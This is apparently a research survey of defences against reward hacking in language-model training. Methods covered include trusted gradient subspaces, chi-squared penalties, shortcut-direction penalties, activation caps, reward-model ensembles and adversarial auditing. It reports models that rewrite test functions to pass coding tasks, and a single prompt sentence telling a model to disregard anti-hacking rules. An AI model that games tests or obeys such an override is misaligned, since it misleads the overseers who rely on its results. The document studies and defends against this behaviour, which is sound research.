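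They first compared the leading output directions at training steps 20 and 80. In a clean run, the cosine between them averaged about 0.8 for nearly every type of weight matrix, or a rotation of about 37°. In a run where the policy hacked the reward, the cosine averaged about 0.6, or a rotation of about 53°, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. The five leading directions showed the same pattern.

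This comparison does not show whether the drift causes hacking. Ordinary training on the loophole data reached a proxy reward near 0.9 within about 50 steps, so the hacking run probably changed strategy between the two checkpoints. A run that switched to a better way of solving the problems might also rotate. The comparison also does not test whether the directions from supervised training match those of clean reinforcement learning.

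The training results are more direct evidence. The table gives the true reward for ordinary training, for two methods that stabilise training without choosing directions, and for trusted subspaces of three sizes. The two stabilising methods are gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights whose loss changes little under small perturbations.

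| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted subspace, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted subspace, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted subspace, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Noise could explain the differences among the ranks, but the gap between the trusted subspaces and the other methods is too large for that. With at most 1,498 evaluation problems and one answer to each, sampling error alone is about 0.013 per value if each answer is scored as right or wrong.

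The projection delayed hacking but did not rule it out. At rank 1, the proxy reward did not reach the hacking level within 400 steps, but at ranks 5 and 10 it reached that level at about step 200. If the stated batch size counts responses, each step used 2,048 responses to 256 prompts, and two epochs took about 190 steps. In that case, the last column of the table stops just before hacking began at ranks 5 and 10.

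### Whether smaller steps explain the delay

A policy that learns more slowly will also take longer to find a loophole. The singular-value weights sum to one, so at rank 10 they shrink the gradient's components tenfold on average. This would shorten every step in plain gradient descent.

The weights cannot fully explain the delay in hacking, because at rank 1 the single weight is 1 and shrinks nothing, yet training at rank 1 went longest without hacking. But the projection also shortens the steps. If a matrix has 2,000 rows and the gradient points in a random direction, a rank-1 projection keeps about 2 percent of its length. A rank-10 projection with equal weights keeps about 0.7 percent, because the tenfold shrinkage outweighs the extra directions. By this rough calculation, training at rank 10 would take the shortest steps and hack last, but it hacked before training at rank 1. Step length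 therefore seems to explain the differences between ranks poorly, though it could still explain much of the delay relative to ordinary training.

The answer also depends on the optimiser, which Deng and colleagues do not name. Adam, a common choice for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's recent size, so shrinking the whole gradient makes little difference. This division can also undo the projection. If the trusted direction is (1, 0.1), Adam may turn a gradient along it into a step close to (1, 1), which points in a different direction. Developers would then have to project Adam's step instead of the gradient.

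Two control runs, neither of which Deng and colleagues report, would help show how much the clean data matters. One would use ordinary gradients, scaled down to give steps of the same length. The other would project onto K random directions. If either run delayed hacking as much while preserving the true reward, the clean data would be contributing little to the result. The restricted policies' peak true rewards are slightly above the peak of ordinary training, which is some evidence that these policies did learn, but the table does not give the true reward before training, so it is unclear how much they learned.

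### Limiting how far behaviour moves

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) restricts the policy's visit counts without needing to know which directions are safe. The method starts from the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy. An optimised policy counts as hacking if its true value falls below the reference policy's.

In their traffic simulator, for example, the true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two agree when autonomous cars drive roughly as people do. A policy optimised for average speed makes the cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moves freely while other drivers wait indefinitely. People almost never drive like this, so the correlation under the reference policy does not reveal the problem.

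The theory bounds how much such behaviour can cost. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and scale visit counts to sum to 1. Let p be the new policy's gain in proxy value and t its gain in true value. Define the error e as the scaled proxy minus r times the scaled true reward. Under the reference policy, its variance is

1 + r² − 2r · r = 1 − r²

If F and F′ are the visit counts of the reference policy and the new policy, then p − rt = e · (F′ − F). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that this product is at most the length of the error times the length of the displacement, with each state and action weighted by how often the reference policy visits it. This gives

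p − rt ≤ √(1 − r²) · √χ²

where χ² is the sum of (F′ − F)²/F over all states and actions. Rearranging gives a lower bound on the true gain:

t ≥ [p − √(1 − r²) · √χ²]/r

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². A stronger correlation calls for a smaller penalty.

The usual KL penalty grows much more slowly than √χ² when a policy makes rare responses more likely. If a policy raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one half, the KL divergence is about 6.2, while √χ² is 500. This is one reason KL penalties can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

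The usual penalty also compares action probabilities, so it can miss large changes in outcomes. In the glucose simulator of Laidlaw and colleagues, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the reference policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. A penalty that compares how often the two policies visit each state detects this change. The two penalties are equivalent for a language model that writes a single response, but they differ for agents that act over many turns.

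### Distance and direction

Because the error's direction is unknown, the Cauchy–Schwarz step replaces the actual overlap between error and displacement with the largest overlap possible for their lengths. Suppose r is 0.8, and a new policy gains 1 in proxy value at a distance √χ² of 1.5. The bound guarantees a true gain of only 0.125. If the displacement is orthogonal to the error, the true gain is exactly 1.25, ten times as much.

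A shorter distance does not make an unsafe direction safe. Some policy has visit counts halfway between those of the reference policy and the new policy. Moving only halfway halves both p and √χ², so the bound halves but keeps its sign. It is positive exactly when

p/√χ² > √(1 − r²)

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the displacement and the proxy, under the same weighting by reference visits. When r = 0.8, the angle must be below about 53°. This is the cone of safe displacements from *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured with a different weighting. The bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* is tighter, but it turns positive at the same angle.

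A limit on distance caps the damage, since a policy at distance √χ² can't lose more than √χ² standard deviations of true reward. A limit on direction doesn't cap it if developers have chosen the wrong direction. If their estimate is 10° off, a displacement orthogonal to it can still produce about 17 percent of the largest possible error for its length. In the example above, the guaranteed gain would fall from 1.25 to about 1.05, and the loss would grow with distance. Developers can use both limits, and Deng and colleagues kept a small KL penalty in their experiments.

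### A safe proxy that the bound rejects

The lower bound may be negative for every change of policy even when improvement is possible. Laidlaw and colleagues construct such a case for every correlation between 0 and 1. With r = 0.5, it amounts to two prompts:

- The first prompt appears two thirds of the time. The reference policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad answer otherwise. The true rewards are 1 and −1, and the proxy rewards are 1 and 0.
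- The second prompt appears one third of the time, and the reference policy always gives it the same answer. The true reward is 0 and the proxy reward is −1.

A policy that always gives the good answer to the first prompt gains 0.41 standard deviations of proxy value and 0.82 of true value. But √χ² is also 0.82, so the bound is (0.41 − 0.87 × 0.82)/0.5, or about −0.60. Smaller improvements have bounds that are closer to zero but still negative, and the penalised objective is highest when the policy does not change.

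The proxy in this example is harmless. It equals half the true reward plus an offset for each prompt (0.5 for the first and −1 for the second), so it is unhackable even under Skalse and colleagues' strict definition. The bound rejects it because the correlation counts the offsets as error. Subtracting each prompt's average score under the reference policy from both rewards raises the correlation to 1, and the bound then equals the true gain. In this case, developers would do better to remove the offsets before measuring the correlation than to accept the larger penalty.

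Laidlaw and colleagues also show that for every correlation there is some environment in which maximising the bound gives the best possible policy. Developers therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether the penalty will leave room for improvement.

### Experiments with the chi-squared penalty

Computing √χ² exactly is impractical in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the policy's visits from the reference policy's and estimated the penalty from its output. They tested the method in four simulated environments and on a language model. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

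| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

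The penalty prevented hacking in every environment, but the improvement varied. It achieved about 85 percent of the gain from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose simulators, but 11 percent in the pandemic simulator, where the policy sets lockdown rules. The best penalty in the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on visited states, achieved 21 percent.

These results use the best penalty strength in each case, which the researchers chose by looking at the true reward. Developers who can't observe the true reward would have to estimate the right strength from the correlation. The language-model result is also weaker evidence than the others, because its "true" reward was a larger reward model. Laidlaw and colleagues found that this larger model could be hacked too, so they did not train a policy on it.

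*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* revisited the four simulated environments, in some cases with weak reference policies, such as one trained to water only some of the tomatoes. Correcting the proxy with simulated human preferences outperformed the strongest of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. The method uses the reference policy only as a source of comparisons, so it still worked when that policy was random. However, longer training on the corrected reward eventually made the glucose policy worse.

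### Penalising a direction in the policy's activations

Limits on weights or visit counts don't depend on what the policy computes while it exploits a reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked for a direction in the policy's hidden states that indicates shortcut-taking. They trained two small open models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard LeetCode programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test, but the models could rewrite the function that ran the tests.

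Wu and Tang found the shortcut direction using 80 pairs of sentences they wrote on subjects other than programming. In one pair, the speaker earns points for closing support tickets, and plans either to close them without fixing anything or to fix the underlying problem. They used the average difference in hidden states over 60 pairs as the direction, and it classified the other 20 pairs correctly. On the programming problems, it ranked a random hacking answer above a random honest one 97 percent of the time. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style did so 51 to 57 percent of the time.

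Their method, advantage modification, works within group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). This algorithm samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which an answer's shortcut score exceeds the group average. If z is positive, the multiplicative version of the method changes the reward R to

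R′ = R · [1 − α · sigmoid(z)]

The additive version subtracts αz from the reward instead. Neither version changes the reward of an answer with a below-average score. Wu and Tang compared both versions, with α = 2, to two alternatives. One removes the shortcut direction from the hidden states while the model generates its training answers. The other penalises answers that a separate language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judges to be exploiting the tests.

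The table gives the percentage of test problems on which each trained model hacked when it could rewrite the tests, and the percentage it solved when it could not.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Direction removed | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Judge penalty | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
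| Additive | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Multiplicative | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No access to tests in training | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

The multiplicative version also reduced hacking in two newer models, from 79.0 to 18.1 percent in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2 to 16.0 percent in Qwen3-8B. Wu and Tang acknowledge that removing access to the tests would be simpler, as the last row of the table shows. They gave the models access so they could study hacking under controlled conditions.

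They attribute the success of the multiplicative version to its focus on answers with high rewards. A simpler reason may be that, with α = 2, the factor in brackets is negative whenever z is positive, because the sigmoid of a positive number is more than one half. The reward for a successful hack with z = 1 then falls from 3.5 to −1.6. With α = 1 it would fall to 0.9, and under the additive version with α = 2 it would fall to 1.5. In Phi-4-mini, the rate of hacking fell from 84.0 to 24.9 percent when α rose from 1 to 2. As with HARVE, the best setting penalises the direction instead of ignoring it.

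A correct solution with an above-average shortcut score also has its reward turned negative. Wu and Tang penalise only above-average scores so that the policy has no incentive to suppress the direction, but GRPO restores that incentive by comparing answers within a group. If two answers are equally correct and only one has an above-average score, GRPO reinforces the other. When the models trained without access to the tests, the multiplicative version did little harm. Phi-4-mini solved 15.0 percent of the problems with it and 15.2 percent without it. The additive version did more harm, reducing the figure to 12.7 percent.

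Wu and Tang say they read the score at the last token of the prompt. That would give every answer in a group the same score, so they presumably read it somewhere in the answer. They found that the shortcut direction barely rotated during reinforcement learning, with a cosine of at least 0.99, but they measured this in models trained without the penalty. A policy trained to lower its score might change how it represents shortcuts.

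### Capping activations in realistic coding tasks

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (October 2026), Meek, Cox and colleagues tested directions of this kind on longer tasks. They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model that could run tools and work for up to 120 turns. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems whose tests were altered so that no honest solution can pass them.

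Meek and colleagues collected transcripts in which the model hacked the tests, and labelled passages where it decided to hack or declined to. Both kinds of passage tend to come just before the model acts, so their average hidden states have something in common that is unrelated to hacking. Subtracting the direction for declining from the direction for hacking removes this shared part. The researchers then capped the hidden state h at one layer, using the resulting direction v, scaled to length 1:

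h_capped = h − max(0, v · h − τ)v

If v · h is below the threshold τ, the cap leaves h unchanged. Otherwise, it moves h back along v until the product equals τ. With τ = −8, a hidden state at −3 moves to −8, and one at −10 stays where it is. The restriction is one-sided, so the model can still move away from hacking.

Each setting covered 30 tasks, with two attempts at each. Without any intervention, the model hacked in 27 percent of attempts and solved 75 percent of the original problems with correct tests. With τ = −8, it hacked in 3 percent and solved 77 percent. With τ = −16, it never hacked and solved 73 percent. The researchers got the best results by adding a vector, optimised to make honest statements more likely, to every hidden state. With this vector, the model never hacked and solved 82 percent. With only 60 attempts per setting, the true hacking rate could still be as high as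 4 percent where the model never hacked, and the changes in the solve rate are within the margin of error.

A prompt containing rules against reward hacking did almost as well, with a hacking rate of 2 percent. But most of the improvement disappeared when one added sentence told the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. Meek and colleagues did not report the same attack against the caps, so their results don't show whether the caps would withstand it.

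After the researchers used 91 examples to choose new strengths, the directions also had some effect on requests outside programming. On 309 other examples, subtracting the hacking direction reduced the hacking rate from 42 to 28 percent. A new optimised vector reduced it to 6 percent, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 4 to 11 percent.

Meek and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one model on one main set of coding tasks, and that each intervention used a single direction instead of a larger subspace. They also did not train the model with a cap in place. This may explain why their results look much better than those of Wu and Tang, whose Phi-4-mini still hacked 72 percent of the time after training with the shortcut direction removed. Wu and Tang suggest that training could change the model's parameters to bypass the blocked direction. The two experiments also used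 different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What a restriction also blocks

Every restriction in this section can block improvements along with exploits. Suppose the gradient of the true reward has a component of length 3 inside the trusted subspace and 4 outside it. For small steps of gradient ascent, the gain in true reward is proportional to the squared length of the gradient, so an unrestricted step would gain 25 units, but the projected step gains only 9. The higher ranks in Deng and colleagues' experiment allow more of both useful and harmful updates, which fits the earlier hacking at ranks 5 and 10.

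The trusted subspace depends on what the clean data cover. If the clean problems contain only algebra, the subspace may lack directions that the model needs for geometry. Clean data can also provide directions that help with an exploit. For example, a model that learns to copy numbers from a question into its working could use the same skill to copy an answer leaked in the prompt. Developers with clean data for the whole task could just train on them, so the method is most useful when a small clean set contains the right skills but the model needs more practice on a larger set that may have loopholes.

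A distance limit uses the reference policy in place of clean data. The bound of Laidlaw and colleagues does not apply to a policy that takes an action the reference policy never takes, and actions it rarely takes incur a very large penalty. In the one-in-a-million example, with r = 0.8, the proxy gain would have to exceed 300 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement. The penalty treats a nonsensical response and a brilliant one alike if the reference policy rarely produces either.

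Blocking honest improvement may encourage hacking. In Wu and Tang's experiments, both models first tried to rewrite the tests, failed, and turned to solving the problems honestly. After about 25 steps, when honest solutions were earning little reward, they went back to rewriting the tests. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. A restriction that slows honest learning more than an exploit could have a similar effect.

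Deng and colleagues suggest updating the trusted directions during training and say they have seen positive results. This would let the subspace follow the 37° rotation they observed in clean training. But each update needs new clean data, because the loophole may already have influenced any directions estimated from the reinforcement-learning run itself.

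## Whether a policy that searches for new exploits will find them

HARVE estimates its directions from answers that have already fooled a reward model, and Deng and colleagues estimate their trusted subspace from a finished training run, so neither estimate uses the answers that a new policy will write. A subspace estimated from old exploits should also cover new ones if most exploits combine a few underlying flaws, but if a stronger optimiser can keep finding different flaws, each edit protects only against earlier policies.

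HARVE's gains on held-out pairs favour the first view, but those pairs contain the same kinds of flaw as the training pairs. Wang and colleagues take the second view, arguing that strong optimisation pushes policies towards answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

### Text and hidden states

A policy can change the hidden state h only by changing the text it writes, and the network computes h from that text through many nonlinear layers. So usually no change to the text moves h exactly along an estimated direction.

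Suppose that adding t units of padding to an answer moves h by (t, t²). If the reward head is (1, 1), the padding raises the score by t + t². Developers collect answers with 0.2 units of padding and estimate the direction as (0.2, 0.04). Removing that direction with α = 1 changes the head to about (−0.15, 0.77).

| Units of padding | Gain under the original head | Gain under the edited head |
|---|---|---|
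| 0.1 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 12 | 6.46 |

The edit works on answers like those in the sample, but a policy can still raise its score by padding much more, because heavier padding moves h in a different direction. Developers could add a second direction to the edit, estimated from heavier padding, but in this two-dimensional example that would reduce the head to zero. In a larger space, the path of h could keep bending into new dimensions as padding increases, so the edit might need many directions for a single feature.

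Policies do go well beyond the range of the training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to summarise forum posts using reward models fitted to human comparisons. The preferred summaries in those comparisons were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Reinforcement learning doubled the length of the policy's summaries, making them much longer than the preferred summaries.

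### Low average error and high regret

A policy's regret is how far its true value falls below the best possible true value. Fluri and colleagues (2025) studied learned rewards that have low average error but still allow high regret.

For example, a reference policy might answer some prompt with a normal answer 99.99 percent of the time and a strange one 0.01 percent of the time. The true rewards are 1 and 0, but the reward model scores the answers 1 and 5. On answers sampled from the reference policy, the average error is only 0.0005, and a benchmark of 1,000 pairs of such answers has an 82 percent chance of containing no strange answer. Yet the policy that maximises the reward model's score always gives the strange answer, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

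With a KL penalty, the result depends heavily on β. The strange answer's share is 0.5 percent at β = 1, 23 percent at β = 0.5 and 99.9 percent at β = 0.25. Researchers could therefore learn almost nothing from a training run with a strong penalty about what happens with a weaker one.

A low enough average error does limit regret. If every response has probability at least p under the audit distribution and the average error is ε, no single error can exceed ε/p. The policy that maximises the proxy then has regret of at most 2ε/p. In the example this limit is 10, which is useless when true rewards lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.000005.

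For language models, p is far too small for this guarantee to help. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so some have a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. Removing the directions behind known errors can lower ε, but it doesn't make rare responses more common in the audit distribution.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when a KL penalty protects the true reward. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, where the error X is the proxy reward minus the true reward. The distribution of X is heavy-tailed if the probability that X exceeds x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

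Suppose a new policy raises the probability of a response with error above some threshold t to 10/t. The average error then increases by about 10 or more, whatever the threshold. The table gives the KL divergence from the reference policy for two error distributions.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL if P(X > t) = t⁻³ (heavy) | KL if P(X > t) = e⁻ᵗ (light) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
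| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain the same proxy reward with almost no KL divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme responses, whereas with the light tail the divergence stays at about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that under any heavy-tailed proxy, some policy has arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy's true value is no higher than the reference policy's. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The chi-squared penalty would reflect the change, since √χ² rises from about 316 in the first row to 10,000 in the second.

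The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that, under an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence would both grow without limit. They think the problem is more likely if developers cap the KL divergence or apply a bounded function to the average proxy reward.

A KL penalty is enough if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward V under the reference policy. The optimal policy reweights each response by

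exp((X + V)/β) = exp(X/β) · exp(V/β)

If X and V are independent and both averages are finite, the first factor has no effect on the distribution of V. The policy then reaches the same true value as one trained on the true reward with the same β, although it moves further from the reference policy. If the error is heavy-tailed, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite and this argument fails. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's true value without limit.

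Independence is a strong assumption. In one of their counterexamples, V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. About one response in 800 has a proxy reward above 6 because of a large error, but only one in a billion has a true reward that high. Selecting for ever higher proxy rewards therefore yields responses whose true reward is at most 1. (The paper gives the limit of the average true reward as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1.)

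The error in this counterexample is uncorrelated with the true reward, and so orthogonal to it in the statistical sense, but optimisation still stops improving the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to build reward models whose errors are "in directions orthogonal to human preferences". For those directions to be unhackable, the errors would also have to be closer to independent of human preferences.

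Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring random text and text written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1 percent of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward with a KL divergence of about 13.4, a very small gain for that much divergence. These results suggest that heavy tails do not explain reward hacking in these models, and they suspect that dependence between error and true reward does. However, they measured the tails of the scores rather than the errors, and they could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

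Removing directions from the reward head would eliminate a heavy tail in the error only if it removed every source of one. If ten independent components of the error are heavy-tailed and an edit removes nine, the remaining error is still heavy-tailed. Developers could instead limit the range of the reward, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can introduce a new error. For example, if a trading system's reward is clipped, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward.

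### Errors that several reward models share

Combining several reward models can reduce errors that developers haven't identified. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five separately pretrained networks and fine-tuning each five times. The reward models were about equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution. They disagreed more about answers from optimised policies, especially when the reward models came from different pretrained networks.

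Eisenstein and colleagues used the reward models for best-of-n selection on the summarisation task. With their largest models, outputs selected by a single reward model beat the reference policy's in 85.3 percent of comparisons. The win rate was 87.3 percent for an ensemble of five reward models built from the same pretrained network, and 90 percent for an ensemble of five built from different pretrained networks. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of the other models' errors.

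Some exploits survived because every reward model in the ensemble rewarded them. On a dialogue task, about 8 percent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were in a list format. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were in that format. On a summarization task where the reward measured factual consistency, the policy's summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

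Averaging doesn't help here because it doesn't remove errors that all members share. Member i's score is u + s + eᵢ, where u is the true reward, s is the shared error and eᵢ is the member's own error. If the members' own errors are independent and have equal variance, the average of these errors across five members has a fifth of the variance of one member's error, but s is unchanged. Penalising disagreement doesn't remove s either, because a shared error doesn't make the members disagree.

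*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews ensembles that need less compute, including several reward heads on one shared network, alongside methods that average the parameters of several models. The findings of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward heads sharing most of a network would have more errors in common.

### Training a policy to attack the reward model

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between reward models to search for exploits. They trained an attacking policy to write answers that the target reward model scored above the reference policy's average but a second reward model scored very low. Human judges then compared these answers with ordinary ones that the target scored lower.

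The judges confirmed that the attacking answer was worse in 100 percent of pairs for a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83 percent for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79 percent for its 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not transfer to the other.

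Ordinary training found far fewer exploits. In a simulated setting where a larger reward model supplied the true reward, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the length that gave the best performance. They counted an answer as a successful attack if its proxy reward was above average and its true reward was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The overtrained policy succeeded on 1.3 percent of test prompts, while the attacking policy succeeded on all of them. A reward model that survives ordinary training may therefore still have many exploits, most of which an ordinary policy may never find.

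To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, in which the losing answer came from an attack on the model, and retrained it from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired models kept improving on the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model, although their best performance was only slightly higher. The difference was barely visible on a fixed test. Accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the general benchmark described above, rose from 83.3 to 84.0 percent.

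This is the best evidence that repeated repair can exhaust a supply of exploits, but the attack looks only for answers on which two reward models disagree, so it misses errors they share. Adding many more than 1,000 attacking answers made the trained policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety among the attacks.

### How well defences work on other exploits

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences after policy training. In its own method, one policy searches for exploits in a fixed reward model, while a classifier called the auditor learns to recognise them from the reward model's hidden states. During later training, the auditor reduces the reward for answers it classifies as exploits. The table gives results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B.

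| Policy | Sycophantic answers (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Coding tests gamed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1 | 142 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6 | 341 | 56.9 |
| Ensemble | 49.8 | 219 | 40.6 |
| Method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6 | 198 | 36.4 |
| Retrained on the new exploits | 43.1 | 184 | 32.3 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 157 | 18.4 |

After retraining on exploits from the new search, the reward model still led to gaming on 32.3 percent of coding tests. Beigi and colleagues say a policy can eventually get around a retrained reward model. Their comparison does not establish this, because retraining may have failed to remove the original exploits. The result does show that finding exploits and adding them to the training data may not be enough to prevent hacking.

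They also trained the auditor on one kind of exploit and used it against the others, which comes closest to testing whether an auditor trained on known exploits works against new ones.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophantic answers (%) | Answer length (tokens) | Coding tests gamed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
| Sycophancy | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Length | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
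| Coding | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |

An auditor trained on sycophancy reduced length 91 percent as much as one trained on length, but it reduced gaming in code only 31 percent as much as one trained on coding. Training on one style bias therefore covered another well but covered code poorly. Exploits also transferred from coding to sycophancy. A policy that searched for exploits only in coding gave sycophantic answers 58.7 percent of the time, up from 36.2 percent before the search.

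The auditor is a nonlinear network, so a linear subspace might capture fewer exploits. Beigi and colleagues tested a probe that used only the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one for each prompt. It ranked a random genuine answer above a random exploit with probability 0.64, compared with 0.82 for the auditor. On cases chosen to reverse the usual relation between that direction and exploitation, the probability fell to 0.43 for the probe and 0.79 for the auditor. This is only indirect evidence against methods like HARVE, because the probe's direction was based on preferences rather than estimated from exploits.

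Policies can also learn to produce exploits that a detector misses, so good results on old exploits may overstate the protection. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports a similar difficulty in games, robot simulations and other environments. Its mitigations reduced hacking by up to 54.6 percent in controlled settings, but the paper found the trade-offs harder in practice, partly because agents adapt.

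### Policies trained on edited reward models

No published study appears to have removed hidden-state directions from a reward model, trained a policy on it with reinforcement learning and then looked for new exploits. Liu and colleagues tested HARVE only on fixed pairs, and Fein and colleagues tested nothing stronger than best-of-64 selection. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suppresses style-related features inside the reward model. This raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models, but RM-Bench is also a fixed test.

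*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It identifies neurons whose activity correlates with five kinds of spurious feature and replaces their activations with median values. The edited reward model then labels pairs of answers, and a policy learns from those labels through direct preference optimisation. The resulting policies gave more truthful answers. But this kind of training uses a fixed set of pairs, so the edited model never scores new answers that the policy produces during training.

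Lamparth and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, but they penalized the number of tokens instead of editing the hidden states. They observed that a bias toward overconfidence replaced the bias toward length.

### An experiment that could settle the question

The missing experiment would alternate between editing the reward model and attacking it:

1. Estimate a hacking subspace from known exploits and remove it from the reward head with α = 1.
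2. Train policies on the edited reward from several reference policies, with progressively weaker KL penalties and longer training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two reference policies.
3. Train separate attacking policies to look for answers with a high edited score and a low true reward.
4. Add the new exploits to the sample, estimate the subspace again and repeat.

If known exploits cover new ones, the subspace should soon stop growing even as the search gets stronger; otherwise, each round of search should keep adding dimensions.

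However, the number of dimensions is not enough by itself, because every successful round adds at least one, even if the new exploits are nearly the same as the old ones. The edited score is constant within the removed subspace, so any new exploit that beats a good answer must differ from that answer in some direction outside the subspace. A better measure is the share of exploits from an independent search that the current edit already scores below good answers. That search should use a reference policy that played no part in estimating the subspace.

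The subspace could also stop growing because the reward has become useless. Removing each new direction shortens the reward head. If every new direction had a cosine of 0.24 with the current head, which was the average for HARVE's fooled pairs, the head would keep 74 percent of its length after ten directions and 23 percent after fifty. A head of length zero would give every response the same reward. Researchers would have to check that training on the edited reward still raises the true reward. They should also remove the same number of random directions from another copy of the head, to see whether the choice of directions matters.

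Failing to find an exploit is evidence only about searches of similar strength. If 300 independent attacks all fail, the success rate of such attacks is probably below 1 percent, but a stronger attack might still succeed.

The amount of computation seems manageable. Bukharin and colleagues needed about 192 GPU-hours to train one eight-billion-parameter policy, so a round with four reference policies and three levels of training would take about 2,300 GPU-hours. Measuring the true reward may be harder, because automated judges can miss the same exploits that the reward model misses. In the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, human judges confirmed 83 percent of the exploits, but Llama 405B, a much larger language model, confirmed only 24 percent.
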